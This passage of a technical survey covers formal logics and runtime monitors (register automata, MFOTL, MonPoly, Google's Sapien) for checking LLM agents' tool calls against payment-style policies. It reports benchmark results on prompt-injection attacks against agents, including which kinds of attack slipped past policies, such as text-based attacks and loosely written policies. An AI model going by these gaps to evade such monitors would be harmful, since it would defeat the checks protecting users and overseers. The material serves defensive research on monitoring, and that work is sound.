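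There are infinitely many names and so infinitely many configurations, but an automaton that tests only equality treats all names alike. If some run leads to a configuration with Ada in x and Bo in y, then renaming Ada to Cy and Bo to Di throughout that run leads to the same state with Cy in x and Di in y. So all that matters is the state, which registers are full, and which full registers hold the same name. For two registers, this leaves five patterns per state (both empty, only x full, only y full, both full and equal, both full and different).

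The algorithm starts with both registers empty and repeatedly adds every pattern reachable in one transition, until it finds no new ones. In the example, a revocation fills y, and a confirmation of the same name makes x equal to y. A payment to that name then satisfies both automata. Substituting a name for the pattern gives the counterexample revoke(Ada) · confirm(Ada) · pay(Ada, 300), so the firm should keep both rules.

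With ten registers there are 678,570 patterns per state, but the search needs only polynomial memory because it can follow one path at a time and remember only the current pattern. The emptiness problem is PSPACE-complete, and Demri and Lazić show that it is PSPACE-hard even for deterministic automata. Libkin and colleagues give another reason why it is decidable. If an automaton with k registers accepts a word, it also accepts one of the same length with at most k + 1 different values. An ordinary finite automaton can therefore test the two-register example using only three names.

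The opposite question, whether every run that follows the revoked payee rule also follows some other rule, is much harder in general. Recognizing the runs that follow the revoked payee rule requires a universal automaton. Its branches can together hold any number of names, so the number of patterns is no longer finite.

How bad this gets depends on the number of registers. Demri and Lazić use data words to describe the runs of a counter machine, a simple program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. Each addition gets a fresh name, and each subtraction cancels the addition with the same name. A universal automaton with one register can check that no name occurs in two additions or in two subtractions, and that no zero test occurs while an addition is uncancelled. It can't check that each subtraction has an earlier addition, because that would mean looking back. Similarly,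 such an automaton can check that the agent pays no invoice twice, but not that it pays only invoices that somebody sent.

As a result, the automaton describes a faulty machine whose counters may go up by themselves. An algorithm can decide whether such a machine can reach its goal, but the time required is not primitive recursive, so it grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. With a second register, a different encoding removes the errors, so the automaton describes an exact counter machine. Minsky proved that no program can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

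The table gives the results for finite runs. Universality is the problem of deciding whether an automaton accepts every run. If an automaton that recognises violations accepts every run, then every run breaks the rule.

| Kind | Accepts if | Emptiness | Universality | Closed under complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | its only run accepts | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | yes |
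| nondeterministic | some run accepts | PSPACE-complete | undecidable (with one register, decidable but not primitive recursive) | no, the complement is universal |
| universal | every run accepts | undecidable (with one register, decidable but not primitive recursive) | PSPACE-complete | no, the complement is nondeterministic |

The second and third rows mirror each other because complementing an automaton of one kind gives an automaton of the other. No algorithm can decide in general whether two nondeterministic automata accept the same runs, because comparing an automaton with one that accepts every run would decide universality, which is undecidable.

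Unambiguous automata are a useful class between the deterministic and the nondeterministic ones. An automaton is unambiguous if it has at most one accepting run on every word, according to *Bidimensional linear recursive sequences and universality of unambiguous register automata* (2021). *Languages of Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems with States* (2025) traces a series of papers on this class that ended with an exponential-time algorithm for universality and equivalence, which takes polynomial time if the number of registers is fixed. The violation automaton for the revoked payee isn't unambiguous, because it has two accepting runs when the agent pays both Ada and Bo after their revocations.

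The difficulty of checking whether two rules, written as deterministic register automata, are equivalent depends on small details of the definition. According to *Register Automata with Permutations*, by Balachander, Filiot and colleagues, the problem is PSPACE-hard if two registers may hold the same value and coNP-complete if registers may be empty. If the definition excludes both, the problem takes polynomial time, but the automata can become very large. The paper's own model lets each transition permute the contents of the registers, which makes some automata exponentially smaller, and equivalence can still be checked in polynomial time. A firm that shortens a policy could use such a test to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

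### Temporal logic with stored values

LTL with the freeze quantifier, the logic that Demri and Lazić study, adds two symbols to LTL. The formula ↓₁ φ stores the current value in register 1 and continues with φ, and ↑₁ is true at positions whose value equals the stored one. The revoked payee rule is then a single formula:

G(revoke → ↓₁ G(pay → ¬↑₁))

At every revocation, the formula stores the name, and from then on no payment may carry it.

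The formula uses one register and only looks forward. We can decide whether any finite run satisfies a given formula of this kind, although the running time is again not primitive recursive. Adding a second register makes the problem undecidable, and so does adding the operator "at some earlier position", even with one register. Over infinite runs, the problem is undecidable even with one register and only forward-looking operators. Demri and Lazić mention several restrictions that earlier work used to regain decidability, and one of them, combinations of safety formulas, would fit the five payment rules.

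*Alternating register automata on finite data words and trees* (Figueira, 2012) shows that the one-register fragment stays decidable when formulas may also quantify over values, as in "for every value seen so far, φ holds" or "for some value that comes later, φ holds". Such a formula can require that after the user closes the account, the agent notifies every payee named so far. The logic stays decidable even if formulas may also compare values by a linear order. The proof orders the automaton's configurations so that every infinite sequence contains an earlier configuration that is below a later one. A search can drop the later one, so it always terminates. Adding the dual quantifiers ("for some value seen so far" or "for every value that comes later") makes the logic undecidable.

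None of these limits affects a monitor that only evaluates a formula on the calls so far.

### Two-variable logic

A different approach is to use first-order logic with variables for positions in the run. The formula x ∼ y means that positions x and y carry the same value, and x < y that x comes earlier. Unlike the freeze logic above, this one can look back as easily as forward. The rule that every payment needs an earlier invoice with the same number is

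∀x ∃y (pay(x) → invoice(y) ∧ y < x ∧ x ∼ y)

and the rule that the agent pays no invoice twice is

∀x ∀y (pay(x) ∧ pay(y) ∧ x ≠ y → ¬ x ∼ y)

Here the value at each position is the invoice number. Both formulas use only two variables, which is the important restriction. Bojańczyk, David and colleagues prove in *Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* that satisfiability is decidable for two-variable formulas with ∼, < and "y is the position after x". The proof translates a formula into an automaton with counters that it can test for zero only at the end of the run. Satisfiability is at least as hard as reachability in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, so it needs at least exponential space. Without the "position after" relation, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

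The logic becomes undecidable if we add a third variable, a linear order on the values, or a second value at each position. All three proofs use Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide whether we can choose a sequence of pairs from a given list of word pairs so that the first words, joined together, spell the same text as the second words. Bojańczyk and colleagues write a formula for runs that contain both texts, in which matching letters carry the same value. Two variables are enough to require that every letter in one text has exactly one partner in the other, but not that the partners come in the same order. Each extension makes it possible to require this order. A third variable lets a formula state that the partners of neighbouring letters are neighbours too, a linear order lets it require the values to increase along both texts, and a second value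 lets it link each letter to the next one.

The limit of one value per position is awkward for tool calls, because a payment has a payee, an amount and often an invoice number, and a policy may need to track two of these across calls. Register automata can avoid this limit by reading each call as several consecutive positions, one for each argument. This encoding doesn't help in general in two-variable logic, since connecting the positions of one call uses up variables.

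### Adding predicates and sums

Register automata that can only test values for equality can't express the amount cap or the approved total. If such an automaton accepts a word, it also accepts any word made by consistently replacing the values, as long as different values stay different. For example, an automaton that accepts approve(400) · pay(300) also accepts approve(400) · pay(900), where the payment exceeds the approved amount.

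Symbolic register automata remove part of this restriction by combining registers with the predicates of the previous section. In *Symbolic Register Automata* (2018), a transition can both test a predicate on the current value and compare that value with the registers. One automaton can therefore enforce the amount cap and check that the payee matches the last confirmed one. *Symbolic Register Automata for Complex Event Recognition and Forecasting* (2021) also lets a condition relate the current event to several stored ones, for example to require that an amount is lower than the previous one.

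Like register automata, both models support union and intersection, but some automata have no complement, and some nondeterministic ones have no deterministic equivalent. *Symbolic Register Automata* identifies a subclass whose automata do have complements. It also notes that determinism matters for monitoring, because a monitor has only one configuration to follow in a deterministic automaton.

Checking the approved total requires addition, and register automata with addition fall outside the decidable cases. If conditions can include statements such as "the current value equals register 1 plus one", an automaton with two registers can simulate a machine with two counters. To add one to the first counter, the automaton requires the next input to be one more than register 1 and stores that input in the register. To subtract one, it requires the next input to be one less and stores it in the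 same way. To test for zero, it compares the register with 0. The automaton accepts some word if and only if the machine halts, so no program can solve the emptiness problem for all automata of this kind.

Checking a run against the approved total still takes only one addition and one comparison per payment. But no general method can compare rules that use stored numbers and unrestricted addition, for example to find out whether one is redundant.

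### Sapien: regular expressions that carry arguments

Google's policy engine, Sapien, does not support such analysis because it tests arguments with Python functions. Its policies describe the permitted sequences of calls and build on the expressions of Libkin and colleagues.

Those expressions add two elements to ordinary regular expressions: a↓x reads a letter a and stores its value in x, and a[x=] reads an a whose value equals x. Leaving out harmless calls, the rule of the last confirmed payee is

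(confirm↓x · pay[x=]*)*

The asterisk means "any number of times". Libkin and colleagues prove that these expressions with memory describe exactly the same sets of runs as register automata. Translating an expression into an automaton takes polynomial time, but translating back can take exponential time. They also study a weaker version in which each stored value is valid only inside a pair of brackets, like a local variable in a program. For this version, the emptiness problem is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete.

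Sapien's expressions combine calls by sequence, choice, repetition and "shuffle", which lets the agent interleave two subtasks in any order. A policy can bind a completed call, with its arguments and result, to a variable and constrain the arguments of later calls. The policy for "Pay my Acme invoice" works like the refund policy in the first section, but it uses a list of invoices instead of transactions and also fixes the vendor as Acme. A variable bound inside a repetition collects a list of all the calls, so a policy can let the agent read any number of emails but forward only a message from Acme that it has read.

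These lists have no fixed size, and the Python functions that test them can count and add, so Sapien's policies are more expressive than register automata.

A language model writes the policy for each task from only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker who plants text in an email or a web page can't influence the policy. Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", depend on information the agent hasn't read yet. For these, the policy contains a placeholder that the model fills in once the agent has read that information. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, a policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model. A wrong answer can't allow a call that the rest of the policy forbids.

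#### How the enforcer follows a run

Sapien compiles the policy into a nondeterministic automaton and keeps a list of its active configurations, each consisting of a state and the values of the variables. It allows a call if at least one configuration has a matching transition, and drops those without one. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a request to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and reply to a question from Bob. Each task consists of an inbox search followed by the action, and the agent may interleave the two tasks.

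1. The agent searches for "Bob". This could be the search for either part, so there are two active configurations.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". Both configurations now have two completed searches, but with the results assigned the opposite way round.
3. The agent forwards message 9. The condition "this is Acme's invoice" holds only in the configuration that assigned the second search to the invoice, and the other one drops out.
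4. The agent replies to message 7, and Sapien checks this message against the result of the first search.

A deterministic automaton would have had to decide after the first search which part that search belonged to. The list can get long, because if n parts all start with an unrestricted search, there are n! ways to assign n searches to them, or 120 for five parts. Libkin and colleagues show that deciding whether a given expression with memory matches a given word is NP-complete, so long lists are hard to avoid in general. The policies in Sapien's tests were evidently small enough for this not to be a problem, since checks without a language model took less than a millisecond per call.

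The enforcer detects forbidden calls, but it doesn't look ahead to check whether the agent can still finish the task. If the invoice list turns out to be empty, the agent has followed the policy and still has no permitted way to pay. This is acceptable for Sapien because it aims to prevent unauthorised calls, and a task can get stuck without making any.

#### What the evaluation found

A policy is insecure if it permits any run that reaches the attacker's goal. If the policy used only equality tests, one could turn the goal into an automaton too and test emptiness. No such general method exists for policies with Python functions, so Tiffany and colleagues searched for attacks. They assumed that the attacker can make the agent propose any call, that every question to a language model during the run gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a placeholder filled from text the attacker controls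 permits everything. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, and as successful if the policy let a known attack through or if another model, playing the attacker, found a way to reach the goal. They settled the remaining cases by hand.

They used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones with over 600 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote their own, aimed at the tools that each task needs. They compared against an allow-list of permitted tools, which a model writes for each task and which doesn't limit arguments.

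| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by allow-list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because a list of tools can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task requires. These figures measure how tight the policies are, not how often attacks succeed in practice, where the model also resists some of them.

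More than 80% of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on the meaning of a text, such as a file or message the agent writes, so comparing arguments can't catch them. On AgentDojo, a single attacker goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks. It only asks the agent to output a certain sentence, and Sapien can't block this because a final answer involves no tool call. On Toolathlon, another 16% succeeded because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have in the policy language. Often it had fixed the folder for a file but not the file name.

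The agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies. On AgentDojo, the agent finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with a policy than without one, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and in 45 without. The failures often came from wrong assumptions about data that the model had not seen when it wrote the policy. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". When Sapien blocked a call on Toolathlon, the agent recovered within one retry 84% of the time. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to a permitted one, mostly because the blocked call was the one the task was about.

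Sapien's main drawback is that tasks take longer. On Toolathlon, a task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien and 548 without any policy, although the agent needed fewer steps with Sapien. On AgentDojo, the average was 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62. Writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time on AgentDojo and about a fifth on Toolathlon.

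## Monitoring rules that quantify over data

Deterministic register automata cannot check the revoked payee rule because the set of revoked names has no maximum size. Runtime verification, the field that checks running programs against formal rules, solves this by letting the monitor's memory grow during the run. Rules can then apply to "every payee" directly, but most questions about all possible runs become undecidable.

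### One small monitor per payee

Trace slicing splits a run into one run per payee and gives each its own ordinary finite monitor. Roşu and Chen worked out the theory in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) and built it into JavaMOP, which adds monitors to Java programs.

To write the revoked payee rule in this style, we first pretend that only one payee exists. Two states are then enough. A revocation moves the automaton from "clear" to "revoked", and a payment in "revoked" is a violation. Roşu and Chen put the symbol Λp in front of such a rule to apply it to every value of the parameter p. Here is a run with three payees, leaving out the amounts:

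pay(Ada) · revoke(Bo) · pay(Cy) · revoke(Ada) · pay(Bo)

| Payee | Slice | State of this payee's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | pay · revoke | revoked |
| Bo | revoke · pay | violation |
| Cy | pay | clear |

The slices contain no names, so each monitor reads a run over a two-letter alphabet. The program has to sort the events by name before it drops the names. If it dropped them first, a single monitor would read pay · revoke · pay and report the harmless payment to Cy. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) presents PyMOP, a slicing tool for Python, and illustrates the same mistake with two files.

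A rule can have several parameters. A binding assigns values to some or all of them, and an event belongs to the slice for a binding if the binding contains every value in the event. Suppose link(p, c) attaches bank account c to payee p, and the agent must not pay p after somebody freezes c. The events freeze(acc1) and pay(Ada) each have only one of the two values, but both belong to the slice for (Ada, acc1). An event without parameters, such as close_session(), belongs to every slice.

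The algorithm keeps a table of bindings, each with the current state of its monitor. When an event arrives, it takes three steps:

1. It combines the event's binding with every binding in the table that does not contradict it.
2. For each combination, it looks up the most specific binding in the table that the combination extends, and copies that monitor's state.
3. It advances the copy by the new event and stores it under the combination.

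For a run of n events with m possible combinations of values, this takes time O(n · m). With 100 payees and 100 accounts, there can be 10,000 pairs. JavaMOP avoids most of this work by starting a monitor only at events that can begin a violation. In the example, only link can begin one, so the table holds only linked pairs.

Roşu and Chen measured JavaMOP's overhead on 15 Java programs with five rules about the correct use of collections. For twelve of the programs, JavaMOP added less than 80% to the running time. The worst case was bloat, a program that constantly loops over collections. Monitoring it for the rule "do not change a collection while looping over it" produced 81 million events, added 569% to the running time and raised peak memory from 4.9 to 146.8 megabytes. The added time was about a quarter of a microsecond per event on a Pentium 4. An agent makes perhaps a few calls per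 minute, so the time per event hardly matters for a shield.

The more serious limits are on what slicing can express. Take the run confirm(Ada) · confirm(Bo) · pay(Ada), which breaks the last confirmed payee rule. Ada's slice is confirm · pay, the same as in the legal run confirm(Ada) · pay(Ada), so her monitor gives both runs the same verdict. We can avoid this by reporting each confirmation twice, once with the name and once as an event "somebody was confirmed", which has no name and belongs to every slice. Each confirmation then updates every payee's monitor, even though the rule needs only one register. The promised payment rule needs the same workaround, because calls that concern other payees still count towards the deadline.

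No such trick helps with the approved total, because the small monitors read only event names and have no amounts to add. Λ can also appear only at the front of a rule, where it means "for every", so it can't express that for every payee there is *some* manager who confirmed that payee before the first payment. Roşu and Chen accept this restriction because nested parameters are harder to understand and slower to monitor.

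### Quantified event automata

Quantified event automata remove some of these limits. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) describes them as an adaptation of Roşu and Chen's slicing. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) defines them as automata over events with variables, where "for every" or "there exists" may bind some of them. The monitor runs one copy of the automaton for each combination of values from the run and combines the verdicts as the quantifiers require. The rule about managers then starts with "for every payee p, there exists a manager m".

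The remaining variables work like registers that can also do arithmetic. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) shows such an automaton for the monitoring tool MarQ, which checks that each user withdraws less than $10,000 in any 28 days. The quantifier ranges over users, and each user's copy of the automaton has its own internal variables, which its transitions can test and update. The approved total needs no quantifier. Each approve(s) stores s and sets the sum to zero, and each payment adds its amount and checks that the sum is at most s.

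### Metric first-order temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm that monitors a large part of this logic.

Tool names become predicates, so pay(p, a) is true at a position if the call there pays amount a to p. Formulas can also compare two values for equality or order. They combine these statements with "and", "or", "not", ∃, ∀ and temporal operators, which include the operators of LTL and operators for the past. ONCE φ means that φ holds now or held at some earlier position. φ SINCE ψ means that ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after that one. Every position has a timestamp, and an operator can carry an interval, so ONCE[0,30) φ means that φ held less than 30 time units ago.

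The revoked payee rule becomes:

G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → ¬ ONCE revoke(p))

The last confirmed payee rule uses SINCE, because nobody else may have been the subject of a confirmation in the meantime:

G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → (¬∃q confirm(q)) SINCE confirm(p))

For the promised payment, we can use the number of calls so far as the clock. If a promise is exactly three calls old, one of the last three calls must have been a payment to that payee:

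G ∀p (ONCE[3,3] promise(p) → ONCE[0,2] ∃a pay(p, a))

Sums need an extension of MFOTL. MonPoly, a monitoring tool for MFOTL, has operators that add up or count values, like those of a database language. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a $10,000 limit on each user's withdrawals over 30 days. In its log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her name with the sum of 12,000. The formula has to include the position of each withdrawal because MonPoly's tables don't keep duplicate rows. Without the positions, the two withdrawals would merge and the sum would stay at 6,000. The approved total has the same form, except that it sums the payments since the latest approval.

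With sums, MFOTL therefore covers all five payment rules without anyone first sorting the arguments into classes. However, an MFOTL predicate takes a flat list of values, while a tool call may contain a list of recipients or a nested record. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider extended MFOTL with a small programming language that has types for such structures. Their monitor reads runs directly in JSON, a text format many programs use to exchange data.

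### How MonPoly evaluates a formula

MonPoly searches for violations, so it evaluates the negation of the rule. For the revoked payee, this is

pay(p, a) ∧ ONCE revoke(p)

It works from the innermost subformulas outwards, computing for each one a finite table of the values that make it true at the current position. Here are the tables for the earlier run, with amounts added.

| Event | revoke(p) | ONCE revoke(p) | pay(p, a) | Whole formula |
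|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay(Ada, 300) | empty | empty | (Ada, 300) | empty |
| revoke(Bo) | Bo | Bo | empty | empty |
| pay(Cy, 50) | empty | Bo | (Cy, 50) | empty |
| revoke(Ada) | Ada | Bo, Ada | empty | empty |
| pay(Bo, 20) | empty | Bo, Ada | (Bo, 20) | (Bo, 20) |

At each event, MonPoly adds the new rows of revoke(p) to the table for ONCE revoke(p). It then joins this table with the one for pay(p, a), as a database would, and keeps the rows whose names match. Each row in the last column is a violation and gives the payee and the amount. MonPoly needs to keep tables between events only for temporal subformulas, and it can discard the others once it has processed the event.

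For a formula with a time limit, each row also has an age. To evaluate φ SINCE[c,d) ψ, the 2008 algorithm adds the elapsed time to every age and deletes the rows that have reached age d or no longer satisfy φ. It then adds the values that satisfy ψ now, with age 0. The formula is true for the rows whose age is at least c.

A shield that checks a proposed call this way keeps the updated tables if the last one is empty. Otherwise it discards the update and blocks the call. This works for formulas about the past. MonPoly also accepts future operators with a deadline, but it postpones its verdict until the deadline. If a manager must approve every published report within six days, MonPoly flags a missing approval after the six days, when the report has already been published. Detecting earlier that a violation is unavoidable is a separate and harder problem.

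### Keeping the tables finite

The formula ¬revoke(p) is true for every name except the one the user just revoked, so its table would be infinite. MonPoly accepts negation only where the table stays finite. In pay(p, a) ∧ ¬ONCE revoke(p), for example, the negated part only removes rows from the finite table of payments. Database theorists call such formulas safe-range. Each free variable (one not bound by a quantifier) must get its values from a part of the formula that has a finite table.

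It is easy to break the condition by accident. Take the rule about reports again, and suppose we look for violations with

publish(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] approve(m, r)

where m is the manager. If nobody approves report 7, then the pair (m, 7) satisfies the formula for every possible m, and there are infinitely many. The violation is a missing approval, so no particular manager belongs in the answer. The formula should be

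publish(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] ∃m approve(m, r)

which has one row for each unapproved report. MonPoly explains which subformula causes the problem, but it doesn't find this correction by itself, as Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu point out.

No program can decide in general whether a formula's answers are always finite, so the tools check the formula's syntax instead and reject some formulas that do always have finite answers. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) compared its own method with MonPoly on only one of its two formulas, because MonPoly's limits on negation ruled out the other. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) loosens the syntactic condition. It also mentions a way to translate any database query into two safe ones. One tests whether the original has infinitely many answers, and the other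 computes the answers if it doesn't.

Another solution, used in the 2008 algorithm, was to store each table as a finite automaton that accepts its rows. A small automaton can describe an infinite set, such as every name except Ada and Bo, so negation and quantifiers can appear anywhere in a rule. MonPoly uses finite tables because the automata are much slower.

### DejaVu and VeriMon

DejaVu, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, also allows unrestricted negation, but it stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are compact flowcharts that test the bits of a number one at a time and end in "yes" or "no". DejaVu numbers the values as they appear and reserves one number for all values that haven't appeared yet. With two bits, Ada could be 00, Bo 01 and Cy 10, and 11 would stand for everybody else. The diagram for the set of revoked payees {Ada, Bo} then only has to test whether the first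 bit is 0. The diagram for the complement uses the same test with the answers swapped, so it is just as small, although the complement contains infinitely many names.

DejaVu's formulas refer only to the past, so every verdict is available immediately. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) compares DejaVu with Reelay, a newer tool that uses the same kind of diagram, on logs of about a million messages each. On six rules without time limits, DejaVu took 4 to 37 microseconds per message and Reelay took 1 to 15.

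Time limits were much harder for DejaVu. On a rule about access, slightly larger limits raised its time per message from 14 to 99 microseconds, and with the next larger limits it didn't finish before the timeout. Reelay took between 5 and 7 microseconds on all the timed rules. Ulus wrote Reelay but also co-wrote DejaVu, which makes a biased comparison somewhat less likely. Reelay's quantified variables can currently hold only strings, so they suit payees but not amounts.

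VeriMon is a monitor for essentially the same formulas as MonPoly, with a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that its verdicts match the definition of the logic. The proof guards against programming mistakes in the monitor that could leave a rule unenforced without anybody noticing, but not against mistakes in the formula or a run that fails to record a revocation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used VeriMon and DejaVu to cross-check MonPoly on recorded agent attacks, and all three flagged the same 347 attacks.

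### Hard to analyse, easy to check

A firm that writes its policy in MFOTL may want to know whether its rules contradict each other, meaning that no run satisfies all of them. No program can decide this for every formula, because a run can build up any finite database. Suppose each event r(x, y) adds the row (x, y) to a table. Then ONCE r(x, y) is true exactly for the rows added so far, and a formula can impose any first-order condition on the table. If its quantifiers range only over values in the table, the formula holds at some position of some run if and only if some finite table meets the condition. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether such a table exists.

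By the same argument, no general test can decide whether one rule makes another redundant, although such a test exists for deterministic register automata. Unlike in two-variable logic, limiting the number of variables or values would not give the firm such a test.

Checking a recorded run is easier, because the run already supplies the table. Only finitely many values have occurred, and the monitor evaluates a formula on them instead of searching through all possible tables. The quantifiers range over infinitely many values, but a formula that only compares values for equality can't distinguish between those that haven't occurred, so one representative is enough for all of them. DejaVu reserves a number for this purpose.

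The check can still take a lot of time and memory if a formula has many variables. A subformula with three free variables and 1,000 possible values for each can have a table of up to a billion rows. For a fixed formula, however, memory grows at most polynomially with the number of values seen so far, as Basin and colleagues proved in 2008 on the assumption that the clock advances after at most a fixed number of positions. The payment agent's rules need much smaller tables, with only one or two columns.

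### The price in memory

The table for the revoked payee gains a row with every newly revoked name. No monitor can avoid this growth, because every revoked name is memorable in the sense of the previous section. The user can revoke any of the 2^n subsets of n names, and the monitor needs a separate state for each, so it needs at least n bits. Roşu and Chen make the same point about the rule that a program may use a key only after authenticating it, since any monitor must store every authenticated key.

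Monitoring payments takes little memory. For a firm with 10,000 payees, the explicit game graph in the first section had 2^10,000 states for the revocations alone, but a monitor stores only its current state, which takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A plain list of a million revoked names, at 20 bytes each, takes 20 megabytes.

Large organisations can also split their logs into slices and run a separate copy of the monitor on each. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu report that a case study with Google used MonPoly this way to check two years of logs, which contained over 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes.

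Monitors for ordinary programs can often delete entries because the object no longer exists. RV, the commercial successor of JavaMOP, discards a monitor once no future event can lead it to a violation, such as when the program has thrown away the loop variable for a collection and nothing can use it again. This and other improvements reduced peak memory on the bloat benchmark from JavaMOP's 146.8 megabytes to 79. A payee's name, however, can turn up in a tool call at any time, so a tool-call monitor can never safely drop a revocation.

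Entries can expire only if the rule allows it. With a time window, the formula becomes

G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → ¬ ONCE[0,90] revoke(p))

where the clock counts days. MonPoly can now delete each revocation after 90 days, and the size of the table depends on how many people the user revokes in that time, however long the agent runs. But a payment to Ada is then legal on day 91. If the firm wants revocations to last until the user confirms the payee again, it can write

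G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → ¬((¬confirm(p)) SINCE revoke(p)))

and MonPoly deletes Ada's row when the user confirms her. Both formulas save memory by changing which payments are legal, so the choice belongs to whoever is responsible for the payments.

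## First-order policies tested on language-model agents

A monitor can check only the events recorded in a run. The formulas for the payment agent assume that every confirmation, revocation and approval appears as an event with its name or amount. Published runs of language-model agents mostly lack such events, and so far their absence has limited first-order rules more than the logic has.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on previously published agent runs from three benchmarks. They took 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 benign runs, all by OpenAI's GPT-4o, from AgentDojo, which Google also used to test Sapien. They also used 483 STAC attack chains, in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one, and 571 R-Judge agent records, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

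### Five general rules

Each of their five general rules covers one class of risky action and requires an earlier approval. The classes are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or a setting. For deletions, the rule is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

A program classifies the tools by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and recognises approvals by words such as "confirm". It discards the arguments, so any approval covers every later risky call in the same run. One STAC chain consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. MonPoly receives only an approval followed by a destructive action and reports no violation, although the deletion is the harmful step and the agent itself made the confirming call.

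| Runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC, at the final harmful call | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

A shield with these rules would interfere with nearly three in ten legitimate AgentDojo tasks. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to pick out runs for human review, but not to block calls. The 70.1% may also overstate how well the rules work, because a violation anywhere in the run counts. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and they treat this as an early warning. But an agent under attack usually works on the user's own task too, so a legitimate payment or email probably triggered some of these warnings.

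Sorting tools by name also caused a mistake that a live shield might never have revealed. The list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which matched the end of "slack" in invite_user_to_slack. Every Slack invitation therefore counted as an approval and disabled the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Why the rules only spotted risky tools

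No AgentDojo run records an approval, so the condition "ONCE approved(a)" is never true and the rule reduces to "never call a tool of this class". Matching tool names against a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the benign runs, since ordinary banking tasks involve payments too. In the travel tasks, which rarely involve payments or outgoing data, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

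Better record-keeping would not fix this in AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The user would need a second turn to approve anything the agent proposed. STAC runs average 2.6 user turns, but the user gives permission before the harmful call in only 3 of the 483 chains.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded agent runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark and the predecessor of τ²-bench, to find out whether approvals are rare in agent runs generally. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data. The runs average seven user turns, and 52.5% contain explicit permission before a data-changing call. The general rules could have distinguished approved from unapproved actions in τ-bench, but it contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks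 those rules would catch. Customers also give permission in the text of their messages, not in a tool call, so another program would have to turn it into an event.

Approvals are not the only thing missing from the attack benchmarks.

| Information in the run | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
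| real timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after the call | none | none | none |

These runs have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "export data only if the user consented in the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. These tests confirm that the time limits work as defined, but they don't show whether such violations are common or whether the rules would catch attacks.

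For future benchmarks, they propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object, the recipient, the source, the approval and session identifiers, the state before and after, and the trust domain. The trust domain would let a rule distinguish, for example, a trusted account lookup from the text of an email. They add that an approval field stays empty if the benchmark never lets the user approve anything.

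### Payments to known payees

Some AgentDojo runs do contain the payees, which allows a rule that looks at the history. In one banking task, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier. The supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In an attacked run with the same three calls, the account number appears only in the text of an email. The rule

G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))

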